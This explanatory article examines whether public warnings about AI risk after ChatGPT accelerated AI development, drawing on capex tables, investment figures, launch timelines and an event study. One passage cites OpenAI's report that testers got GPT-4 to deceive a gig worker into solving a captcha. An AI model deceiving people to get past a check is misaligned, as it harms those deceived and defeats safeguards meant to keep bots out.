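# Did alarm about AI speed up its development? The investment surge and race after ChatGPT

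## What is the claim that alarm about AI sped AI up?

After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, spending on artificial intelligence, the number of companies building it and the pace of new releases all rose sharply. Over the same years, many prominent people, including the heads of some of those companies, warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Some critics, and some of the people who gave the warnings, think that talk of how powerful and dangerous AI might become drew in founders, investors and governments, who then sped up its development. If they are right, the warnings brought about the opposite of what the speakers wanted.

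Acceleration here means that AI capabilities arrived earlier than they otherwise would have. Higher spending may cause acceleration, but it is not the same thing, since a company can spend a great deal of money and make no progress. Anyone who claims that the warnings accelerated AI is also making a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without them.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

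OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a free research preview and saying it wanted users' feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). Expectations inside the company were low. Willison (2023), on a weblog about software and AI, quoted an account in which some employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it had passed a million users within five days.

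GPT-4, a more capable model from the same company, came out on 14 March 2023. The first of the big public warnings, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. More than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter, as it is usually called, by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the halt, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols and submit to outside audits. The institute also asked governments for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing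 power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The halt proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which the institute published on 31 March, said the halt would affect "a very small pool of actors" and would not apply to ordinary AI research or products already on sale.

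The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Two ran AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Three were research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent names included nobody who ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. These were the frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest capability of the day) that would have had to do most of the stopping. The institute admitted that the letter had leaked before its embargo ended and that pranksters had added false names to the early list. By 5 May the count was 27,565, and a later version of the institute's page gives 31,810.

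At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google and began to speak publicly about the technology's dangers. His name came first on the next warning, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May. The *Statement on AI Risk*, or extinction statement, is a single sentence of 22 words. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

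This time the heads of the big labs signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Russell signed again, as did senior executives at Microsoft, professors at Chinese universities, Bill Gates and a sitting US congressman, Ted Lieu. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported over 350 signatories and said that nobody had yet implemented the moratorium from March.

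The extinction statement did not ask for a halt, a law or a limit on computing power. Its sponsors wanted to make it easier to talk about the worst risks, and to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The heads of the leading labs signed this statement, which required nothing specific of them, after not signing the one that told them to stop. One innocent explanation is that a sentence is easier to agree with than a page of policy, but some readers suspected other motives. On the day the statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy.

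### The argument that warnings backfire

The claim is older than the pause letter, and its most careful versions come from people who want AI slowed down. According to one supporter of a pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned years before ChatGPT that such systems could be very dangerous. Many people who heard them decided that AI was dangerous and should not be built, but a few decided that it was powerful and that they had better be the ones to build it. In this account, those few started the AI race, in which each developer's pace depends on the fear that a rival will build such systems first.

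Campaigners for a pause now take the same message to politicians, who have less background in the subject and more reason to think in terms of rivals. Some governments will conclude that AI must not be built, but others will conclude that they must build it first, and a government that decides this can do more harm than a founder can. The pause supporter weighed this risk against the hope that a pause might buy a few years for safety research, and was about 50:50 on whether pause advocacy does net good or net harm.

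That verdict is milder than the thesis sometimes becomes in retelling. The same writer did not think the early warnings had done net harm, because they had also produced a field of researchers working on the safety problem. Others disagreed. Some held that the early warnings had contributed directly to the founding and first funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no amount of safety research made up for it. Others thought the worry had come too late to matter, because ChatGPT was in use everywhere, billions of dollars were committed, and one more letter could hardly do more to spread the news that AI is powerful. The reply was that politicians have many other things to think about, and could still give AI much more attention, or less.

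A warning about AI could persuade nearly everyone who hears it and still speed up development. Suppose a thousand capable people hear that AI is dangerous, and 995 of them stay out of the field while five start companies. If most of the 995 were never going to build AI anyway, their staying out slows development very little, while the five companies add to it. The effect is different when a listener has the power to stop other people from building, as a legislature does. One persuaded regulator can outweigh many founders, so whether warnings speed AI up or slow it down overall depends heavily on who hears them.

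### Warnings and demonstrations

People often support the claim that alarm about AI sped up its development with evidence about something else. A typical argument is that ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI from people who would never otherwise have looked at the field, that the company behind it grew out of worries about AI safety, and that the safety movement therefore created the race. The first claim may well be true, but it describes the effect of a product rather than the effect of alarm.

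A warning is a public statement that AI is or may become dangerous, such as an open letter, testimony to a legislature or a developer's notice about its own model. A demonstration is a public showing of what a system can do. It can impress or frighten people without anyone issuing a warning. Alarm is the concern that the two produce together. Because they arrived within months of each other, it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other. For example, a politician who became worried about AI in the summer of 2023 had probably both heard of the extinction statement and used ChatGPT.

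ChatGPT came out almost four months before the pause letter, so neither that letter nor the extinction statement can explain the money and effort companies had committed by mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute complained in the letter itself that the labs had spent "recent months" in an "out-of-control race". Neither text could have started a race that was already under way. Either could have sped it up afterwards, but that is a smaller claim and harder to check.

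One complication is that warnings about AI rely on demonstrations of what it can do. To show that AI had become dangerous, the pause letter stated that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper that described the model as showing sparks of general intelligence. An investor could have read the same sentence and references as a reason to invest. The institute's FAQ similarly cited OpenAI's report that testers had got GPT-4 to trick a gig worker into solving a captcha (one of the puzzles websites use to keep bots out). OpenAI reported this as a risk, but it is also fairly good evidence that GPT-4 is capable.

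The other complication is the length of the causal chain. If fear of AI led people to found OpenAI, then ChatGPT and its effects are partly a result of warnings given a decade earlier. Earlier and later warnings therefore have to be judged separately. A case against the warnings of the 2000s and 2010s would have to show that they helped lead to the founding of the labs. The letters of 2023 came after ChatGPT, so their effects would have to be found in what investors, companies and governments did next.

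### Three routes from warning to acceleration

A warning could speed AI up through founders, through investors and customers, or through governments. Each route requires evidence that the audience acted, that it acted because of the warning rather than a demonstration or ordinary ambition, and that AI then arrived sooner than it otherwise would have. Most arguments for the thesis show that somebody acted and assume the other two points.

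A founder who believes that somebody will build a catastrophic machine may decide to build a safer one first. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, questions this reasoning. It describes how people who fear that someone's machine will take over the world and destroy humanity can try to build machines that take over earlier without destroying humanity. Grace thought it was at least worth considering how to prevent such machines from being built instead.

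Founders who have expressed fear of AI are easy to find, but it is hard to show that fear was what made them start their companies. They could also see a scientific prize and a fortune, and saying "we are building it to make it safe" makes a company look good. Letters and emails from before the founding would be better evidence than later interviews. The effect on speed is also uncertain. A new entrant, meaning a company or state that starts building frontier AI after others have begun, adds competition, which may make everyone hurry. But it also divides a limited supply of skilled researchers and advanced chips among more organizations, which could slow the leader down. And if another company would have produced much the same systems a few months later, the new entrant sped up development by those few months.

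In this version of the claim, **investors and customers** take warnings that AI is dangerous as a sign that it is capable enough to be commercially useful. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The scholar Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that spreads the inflated claims made for a technology. The Future of Life Institute anticipated the objection and included in its FAQ the question of whether the letter would just fuel AI hype. It answered that AI really was advancing quickly and that human-level systems might come sooner than many expected. That answer addresses the charge of exaggeration, but not the worry that a true statement about AI's power might also attract money.

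Baker's accusation is about the motive for the warnings, while the thesis is about their effect. A warning may or may not attract money, whether it is cynical or sincere. Establishing the effect would require evidence that investors or buyers put in money because of the talk of danger, and not just because of what they could learn by trying ChatGPT. It would also require knowing how the money was spent. Spending on larger training runs or better research could bring new capabilities forward, but spending on advertising or another imitation of an existing chatbot probably did not.

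Governments may invest in AI because they fear a rival state. Samin (2023), in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, warned other campaigners that talk of a dangerous technology can easily lead governments to race to invest in it instead of preventing everyone from getting it. He thought intelligence agencies would hear points about capabilities "ten times louder than danger-related points". His example was a campaign group whose web page predicted that bad actors would use AI to hack nearly everything. An official could take that as a reason to restrict AI or to fund it for cyberattack. The group changed its material after Samin raised this and other problems.

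Samin thought campaigners should explain the danger properly rather than keep quiet. A warning about misuse by criminals or enemies makes AI sound like a weapon, and governments are used to wanting weapons before their enemies have them. They have much less reason to want AI if the warning is that nobody would be able to control it, including the government that paid for it. He also ranked the risk of a race below the risk that lawmakers would pass rules aimed at lesser harms and then consider the matter closed. He later added notes to the post saying that his views had changed.

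For this route, budgets, speeches and strategy papers can show that a government acted, and sometimes what its officials said they feared. Those officials may have feared AI itself, a rival's AI, or missing out on an industry, and only some of those fears could have come from a warning. Proof that a government acted also doesn't show that AI development sped up. Private companies train the most capable models, so a ministry program several years behind them may change very little about when the next capability arrives. A government is much more likely to bring that date forward if it gives the leading companies money, electricity or chips that they could not otherwise get.

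## How much did spending, entry and launches rise after ChatGPT?

Four American companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, pay for a large part of the data centers and chips that AI models run on. Their capital expenditure, or capex, is what they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Listed companies have to report it every quarter, so it is a better record of the surge than announcements of future plans. It is still rough, because none of the four reports how much of its capex goes to AI.

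### Capital expenditure before and after 2022

The first table gives cash capex at three of the companies, in billions of dollars. The Amazon and Microsoft figures come from TickerLeague, a site that compiles data from company filings. Microsoft's figures are for years ending in June. The Alphabet figures come from a similar site, Finboard, except for 2025, which comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by the blogger and investor Charles Fitzgerald.

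| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft (year to June) | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23.5 | 16.9 | 13.9 | 54 |
| 2020 | 22.3 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 78 |
| 2021 | 24.6 | 61.1 | 20.6 | 106 |
| 2022 | 31.5 | 63.7 | 23.9 | 119 |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 52.7 | 28.1 | 113 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 44.5 | 180 |
| 2025 | 91.5 | 131.8 | 64.6 | 288 |

Capex at the three companies together grew by about 30% a year from 2019 to 2022, and by about 34% a year from 2022 to 2025. It would be hard to tell from these two rates alone that anything changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

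Amazon distorts the comparison because its capex almost quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, and during the pandemic it was building warehouses and delivery centers as well as data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the ten-year share of its cloud business, AWS, at only 44% of the company's capex. Capex growth at the other two companies rose from about 14% a year before 2022 to about 41% a year after, which is probably the fairer comparison.

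The growth rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, fitted an exponential curve to the combined quarterly capex of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. It found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. But 2023 was a low starting point. Voronoi, a site for charts, gives annual totals for the same five companies of $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025, or growth of about 40% a year. The lower rate is a better guide to how much changed after ChatGPT, because the higher one describes the boom once it was under way.

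Most of the rise in annual capex came from 2024 onwards, although John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research quoted by CIO Dive, dates the boom to ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". In 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, AWS and Meta cut their capex and Alphabet's rose by about 2%. Only Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, sped up its spending immediately, with a 45% rise over the calendar year, including leased equipment. Google had declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT, but its building program took more than a year to speed up noticeably, according to Platformonomics.

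Companies' total spending had not yet risen in 2023, but they were probably already moving money from other equipment to AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter surged that year and has grown more slowly since, at about 2.5 times a year.

### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

The second table covers all four companies by calendar year and includes finance leases, under which a company gets servers now and pays for them over their working lives. The 2025 and 2026 figures are Fitzgerald's. The 2024 figures are calculated from his 2025 figures and growth rates, except for Alphabet, which made little use of these leases.

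| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 52.5 | 83.7 | 39.2 | 75.6 | 251 |
| 2025 | 91.5 | 134.7 | 72.2 | 118 | 416 |
| 2026 (October guidance) | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Meta's 2023 capex, worked back in the same way, was about $28 billion, so it will have roughly quintupled in three years if the company spends what it expects to. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Their initial guidance for the full year, in January, was a little over $640 billion.

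Small changes in guidance often mean less than they seem to. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Webull explained that an earlier cut, to $175 billion, came from a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases. Microsoft's finance chief said the company's expectations otherwise "remain unchanged".

The companies have not given spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America's estimate for the large data-center companies goes as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX may also become a big spender. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports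 that it plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be more than any of the four is spending this year, but it is only a plan.

Sources disagree on how much the same four companies spent in 2025. Bloomberg's total was $359 billion, as quoted in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), while Fortune (2026) gave about $410 billion and Fitzgerald $416 billion. Leases are one reason the totals differ. Taking the lowest number for one year and the highest for the next can make growth look much faster than it was.

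This spending rose faster than business investment in general. According to S&P Global (2026), the four companies and Oracle accounted for 13% of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and analysts expect 52% by 2028. General inflation or a good year for business would have raised every company's spending and left that share about the same.

### How much of the capex is not for AI?

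Almost $40 billion of Amazon's capex in 2025, about 9% of the four companies' total, went to things other than AWS, mainly its retail business. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, and the remaining $27.6 billion was about 13% of what all four spent.

These figures are a minimum for the non-AI share, because data centers also run web search, YouTube and ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI notes that the companies attribute the growth to AI on their earnings calls but don't disclose how much of it is due to AI. The more detailed breakdowns available don't separate servers that train models from servers that handle email. Alphabet reported that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, and the rest to data centers. Epoch AI has a way to split Microsoft's property into land, buildings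 and computer equipment.

A crude alternative is to estimate AI's share from the increase in spending. Voronoi's totals for the five companies rose by $286 billion between 2022 and 2025, or 64% of what they spent in 2025. If all the added money went to AI and old budgets didn't change, AI received that 64% plus whatever it was already getting in 2022. Both assumptions are doubtful because Amazon's retail spending may also have grown, which would make the estimate too high, and companies may have moved old budgets to AI, which would make it too low. It seems safe to say that most of the 2025 total went to AI, but not to give a precise share.

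### Paying for it

In 2023 these companies could pay for their data centers out of earnings, but that is getting harder. Epoch AI found that cash capex at the five companies was growing by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23%. If those trends continue, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capex than their operations brought in. Over the year to September, Fitzgerald's measure of spare cash at the four companies was down 70%. The five companies issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. So the pace of building depends more on outside lenders' confidence in AI now than it did when the letters of 2023 came out. The companies are still profitable because accounting rules spread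 the cost of a server over several years.

### Private investment and newly funded companies

Venture capital, the money invested in young private companies, followed a different path. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks private investment in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Its wider measure, corporate investment, adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. The table gives worldwide figures in billions of dollars.

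| Year | Private investment | All corporate investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

Private investment in 2025 was about 2.4 times its 2021 level, and almost all of the increase came in the last year. It had tripled since 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, but that comparison starts from a poor year for venture funding generally, after the boom of 2021, when interest rates were low.

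Private investment in AI also fell by about 8% in 2023, although ChatGPT was available all year and the warnings had been in the news since March. The totals therefore don't show a general rush of private money into AI that year. ChatGPT and the warnings may still have attracted money. The fall might have been steeper without them, and investors could have moved money into chatbots from other kinds of AI.

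Stanford HAI counted 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025, up 70.8%, which implies about 2,050 in 2024. Few of them compete with OpenAI. Only 311 were generative AI companies, which make systems that produce text, images or other content, and many of those must be building products on another company's model.

The money was far more concentrated than the number of companies suggests. Investors made 28 deals of over $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 in 2024, and OpenAI's $40 billion round was equal to about 12% of the year's private investment. The yearly total therefore depends heavily on how a few investors judge a few companies.

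### Who entered, and when

Few of the thousands of startups tried to build frontier AI. The table shows when the main entrants began work on large general-purpose models. Dates are for the start of the company or its modeling effort, since a first product can come much later.

| Period | Developers |
|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, Cohere; in China, Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax |
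| 2023 | xAI (United States), Mistral AI (France); in China, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Baichuan, 01.AI and the phone maker Xiaomi |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence (United States) |
| 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab (United States) |

Entry peaked in 2023, and most of that year's entrants were Chinese. Most of the companies that led the field before the boom still led it afterwards, and Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax were all founded before ChatGPT came out. Some entrants later changed direction. By 2025, 01.AI had stopped training very large models, and Baichuan had turned mainly to medicine.

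Some newcomers raised sums that few established companies could have raised a few years earlier. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded with other former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first round at a valuation of $12 billion.

The number of model releases is another measure of how crowded the field became. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, summarizing the Stanford figures, reports that American companies released 50 AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies released 30. American private investment was 23 times China's, partly because the comparison excludes Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Still, American companies released less than twice as many models, which suggests that private investment is a poor measure of how many models a country can produce.

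### The pace of launches

The launches clustered in early 2023. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine the next day. Meta released LLaMA to researchers on 24 February. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude. Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later, and on 21 March Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain.

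All of this happened before the pause letter. Competition with ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the hurry at Google and Microsoft, but it was releases that they hurried. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and then tested and adjusted it before release. Launching a product three months early gives users a capability sooner, but doesn't mean the company could build it sooner. An early launch can still speed up development if rivals learn from the product or investors fund the next one.

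After that burst, GPT-4 went most of a year without a rival that clearly beat it. The top model then changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, by Epoch AI's count, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

This is good evidence of a close contest, but weaker evidence of fast progress. If four companies have models of nearly equal ability and each releases a slight improvement every few months, the lead will change often even if the best model improves slowly. A single company with a large lead could improve its models much faster and never lose first place. To tell whether AI improved more quickly, we have to look at how good the best model was over time.

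### Did capability itself speed up?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It rose about 15 points a year after that date, which implies about 8 points a year before it.

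The April 2024 date comes from fitting two connected straight lines to the record of top scores and choosing the bend that fits best. This is a reasonable way to look for a change of pace, but it will produce a best date even if the change was gradual. There are also few record-setting models to fit, and GPT-4's long stay at the top, with no new records, lowers the slope of the earlier period. I would read the date as some time around 2024.

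That bend came sixteen months after ChatGPT's release, so several things could have caused it. One is investment, because if companies raised money and ordered chips in 2023, the models trained on those chips would have started to appear in 2024. Another is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Either the estimate is a little early or something else had already started to raise the scores. More competitors near the frontier could also have contributed.

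The timing is even less helpful for separating the effect of ChatGPT from that of the 2023 warnings, which followed its release within six months. Models are finished a year or more after the decision to spend on them, and the estimated date of the speed-up could be off by months, so a speed-up in 2024 fits either explanation about equally well.

After the break, capex kept growing by around 70% a year, but a later Epoch AI estimate, with data to September 2026, put the index's growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The pace of progress had stepped up once and then held roughly steady while spending multiplied, which counts against the idea that more money simply buys faster progress. Each further point may cost more than the last, so that the extra money kept progress from slowing down. If so, cutting the spending would have delayed later models, even though increasing it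 didn't speed up progress.

Much of the money also never reaches the labs building the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other users. A cloud company may rent its chips to a bank or use them to rank advertisements, and both count as AI spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects this could stop working within a few years, once the top labs use so much of the total that their growth depends on how fast manufacturers can make chips.

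## Did the money follow the product or the warnings?

The simplest way to test whether the warnings of 2023 set off the rush into AI is to put the two in date order, since a cause has to come before its effect. This can rule out a warning as the cause of anything that happened before it, but it can't show that the warning caused what came later, because companies did plenty of things after March 2023 that had nothing to do with open letters.

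### The order of events

| Date | Event | Pause letter out? | Extinction statement out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2022 | Press reports advanced talks on new Microsoft money for OpenAI | No | No |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | No | No |
| By 21 December 2022 | Google's management declares a "code red" | No | No |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces its new investment in OpenAI | No | No |
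| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | No | No |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces the new Bing | No | No |
| 22 February 2023 | Nvidia reports a jump in AI activity | No | No |
| 24 May 2023 | Nvidia forecasts revenue more than 50% above analysts' estimates | Yes | No |

The extinction statement came after everything in the table, and the pause letter came after everything except Nvidia's forecast in May.

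The first row also predates ChatGPT. Six weeks before the chatbot came out, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) relayed reports from The Information and the Wall Street Journal that the two companies were discussing a new funding round of unknown size. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why Microsoft wanted to invest more, though it may have affected how much. A stock sale in 2021 had implied a valuation of nearly $20 billion for OpenAI. By January 2023, according to Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT*, employees and early investors were selling shares at a valuation of $29 billion. Microsoft (2023) announced the deal on 23 January as the "third phase" of the partnership and described it only as a multiyear, multibillion-dollar investment.

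Google reacted to the product within weeks. Grant and Metz, who had an internal memo and audio recording, broke the story of the company's "code red" in the New York Times. They reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other teams to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. The exact day Google declared the code red isn't public, but *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) was already summarizing the report on 21 December. Pichai later said he hadn't used the phrase himself, though he didn't deny that someone had.

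A few months earlier, in the summer of 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient. This dramatic claim about AI's power was false, but it got enormous attention. Google still kept LaMDA from general release. It released Bard, which ran on LaMDA, in response to a rival's product, ChatGPT. This is only one case, and Google's managers knew better than to believe Lemoine, but it suggests that talk about AI influenced them less than a competitor with a million users did.

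Nvidia is the best place to look for a change in demand because it makes most of the chips that AI developers use, and its customers have to order before they can build. On a call with analysts on 22 February 2023, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that activity around its AI chips had "gone through the roof in the last 60 days", according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. Those 60 days began around Christmas, and the call took place four weeks before the pause letter.

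The May forecast is the only hard case in the table. Nvidia told investors to expect revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter, when analysts had expected $7.15 billion and the previous quarter's revenue had been $7.19 billion. By then the pause letter had been in the news for eight weeks and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about AI's dangers. But in an interview reported by Reuters (Mehta and Nellis, 2023, *Nvidia forecasts second-quarter revenue above estimates*), Huang said that new demand was already "incredibly steep" in January, before either warning, and that Nvidia had had to place additional orders with its own suppliers. The warnings could still have added to the orders, and some customers probably did order after reading the pause letter, but the surge was already a few months old.

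### What executives gave as their reasons

Google was alarmed about its search business. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and a chatbot that answers a question in a few sentences gives people less reason to click on an advertisement. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee running a competing startup, told Grant and Metz that Google had "a business model issue". Carpenter (2022) had raised the same concern in the press within a week of ChatGPT's release, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*

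Press reports after the pause letter still described Google's fear of losing search business. In April 2023 it emerged that Samsung had considered replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which would have ended a contract worth about $3 billion a year. Fortune's *Google's search dominance made it complacent until now* (2023) described a "sense of panic" inside Google about the speed of the change.

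Microsoft was competing for the same market. At the Bing launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called search the largest software category on the planet and announced that "a race starts today", according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. He told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". These remarks came six weeks before the pause letter's complaint about a race. Nadella later put them down to "exuberance", as The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported, so we shouldn't treat them as a careful statement of corporate strategy, but they do show that the rival he had in mind was Google.

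Besides search, Microsoft had an interest in Azure, its cloud business, which rents out computing power. OpenAI was a large and growing user of Azure. In October 2022, The Information reported in *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft* that a new deal could increase Azure's usage and keep OpenAI's business away from Amazon and Google. Some of the money Microsoft put into OpenAI would come back as payment for computing.

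Huang's account of his customers shows the fear of being left behind most clearly. He told analysts in February 2023 that software companies everywhere were "either alerted or shocked into alert" or already working on something like ChatGPT. *Nvidia CEO says A.I. has hit an ‘inflection point’ as he praises* (Gordon, 2023) reported his remark that businesses had a "sense of urgency" about AI. In May he said that companies were "racing" to install the hardware for generative AI. This was a kind of alarm, and it may well have sped up spending. But a working chatbot was enough to cause it without any warning about AI's dangers, and these buyers were worried about their own sales.

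Public statements like these are weak evidence on their own. Huang sells chips, so he has a reason to tell investors that demand is urgent. A chief executive who had privately decided to spend more after reading the pause letter would probably still talk to shareholders about customers and growth. Google's internal material is better evidence because nobody prepared it for investors, and it supports the public account that ChatGPT threatened the business.

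### Altman's email of October 2022

On 1 October 2022, sixty days before ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman emailed OpenAI's board about open-source strategy. The email came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Willison published an extract in July 2026. Altman wanted to create and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that people could run on their own computers, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and its head, Emad Mostaque, signed the pause letter in March 2023.

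Altman added that such a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded", presumably because investors won't pay a startup to build something that OpenAI already gives away. So he was considering how to affect rivals' funding before ChatGPT and the code red, and half a year before the pause letter. The leading developers didn't start thinking about each other because of the 2023 letters.

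This is only one email, and the plan it proposes seems to have gone nowhere for a long time. In February 2025 Altman was still saying that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. The email also doesn't explain ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's servers and not on people's computers. But competition played some part in ChatGPT's release too. According to a Forbes account that Willison quotes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on more specialized products. It reversed that decision in November, after those products failed to catch on inside the company and while tools like Stable Diffusion were setting off a boom. If Altman hoped that free releases would keep new rivals from raising money, ChatGPT had the opposite effect, since more developers entered the field in 2023 than in any later year.

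### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

Researchers can use share prices to separate the effects of products from those of warnings more systematically. In an event study, they check whether the companies most affected by a piece of news gained or lost value relative to other companies around the date it arrived. They compare companies because the whole market may rise that week for other reasons.

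In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, the best-known study of ChatGPT's release, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of each company's work a chatbot could speed up. They had an OpenAI model score 19,265 tasks from a US government database covering 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT would cut the time needed by at least half, 0.5 if it could do so only with extra software built on top, and 0 otherwise. They averaged the scores to get each occupation's exposure, then weighted occupations by their share of a company's staff to get the exposure of 2,518 listed US firms. Exposure was high for IBM and low for Starbucks and Walmart.

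Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and compared the top group with the bottom one from 30 November to 14 December 2022. Shares in the most exposed firms returned 0.44 percentage points more per day, which adds up to almost 5% over the two weeks. The gap remained when they compared firms within the same industry and when they left out the technology sector. It had not been widening before those two weeks, and it persisted afterwards.

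Five percent is a lot for two weeks, across thousands of firms, in response to a free research preview. But this is a single event, and other news arrived at the same time. On the day of ChatGPT's release, for instance, the head of the Federal Reserve signaled slower interest-rate rises and share prices jumped. The controls for the market and other known influences on returns should remove most of the effect of such news, but perhaps not all.

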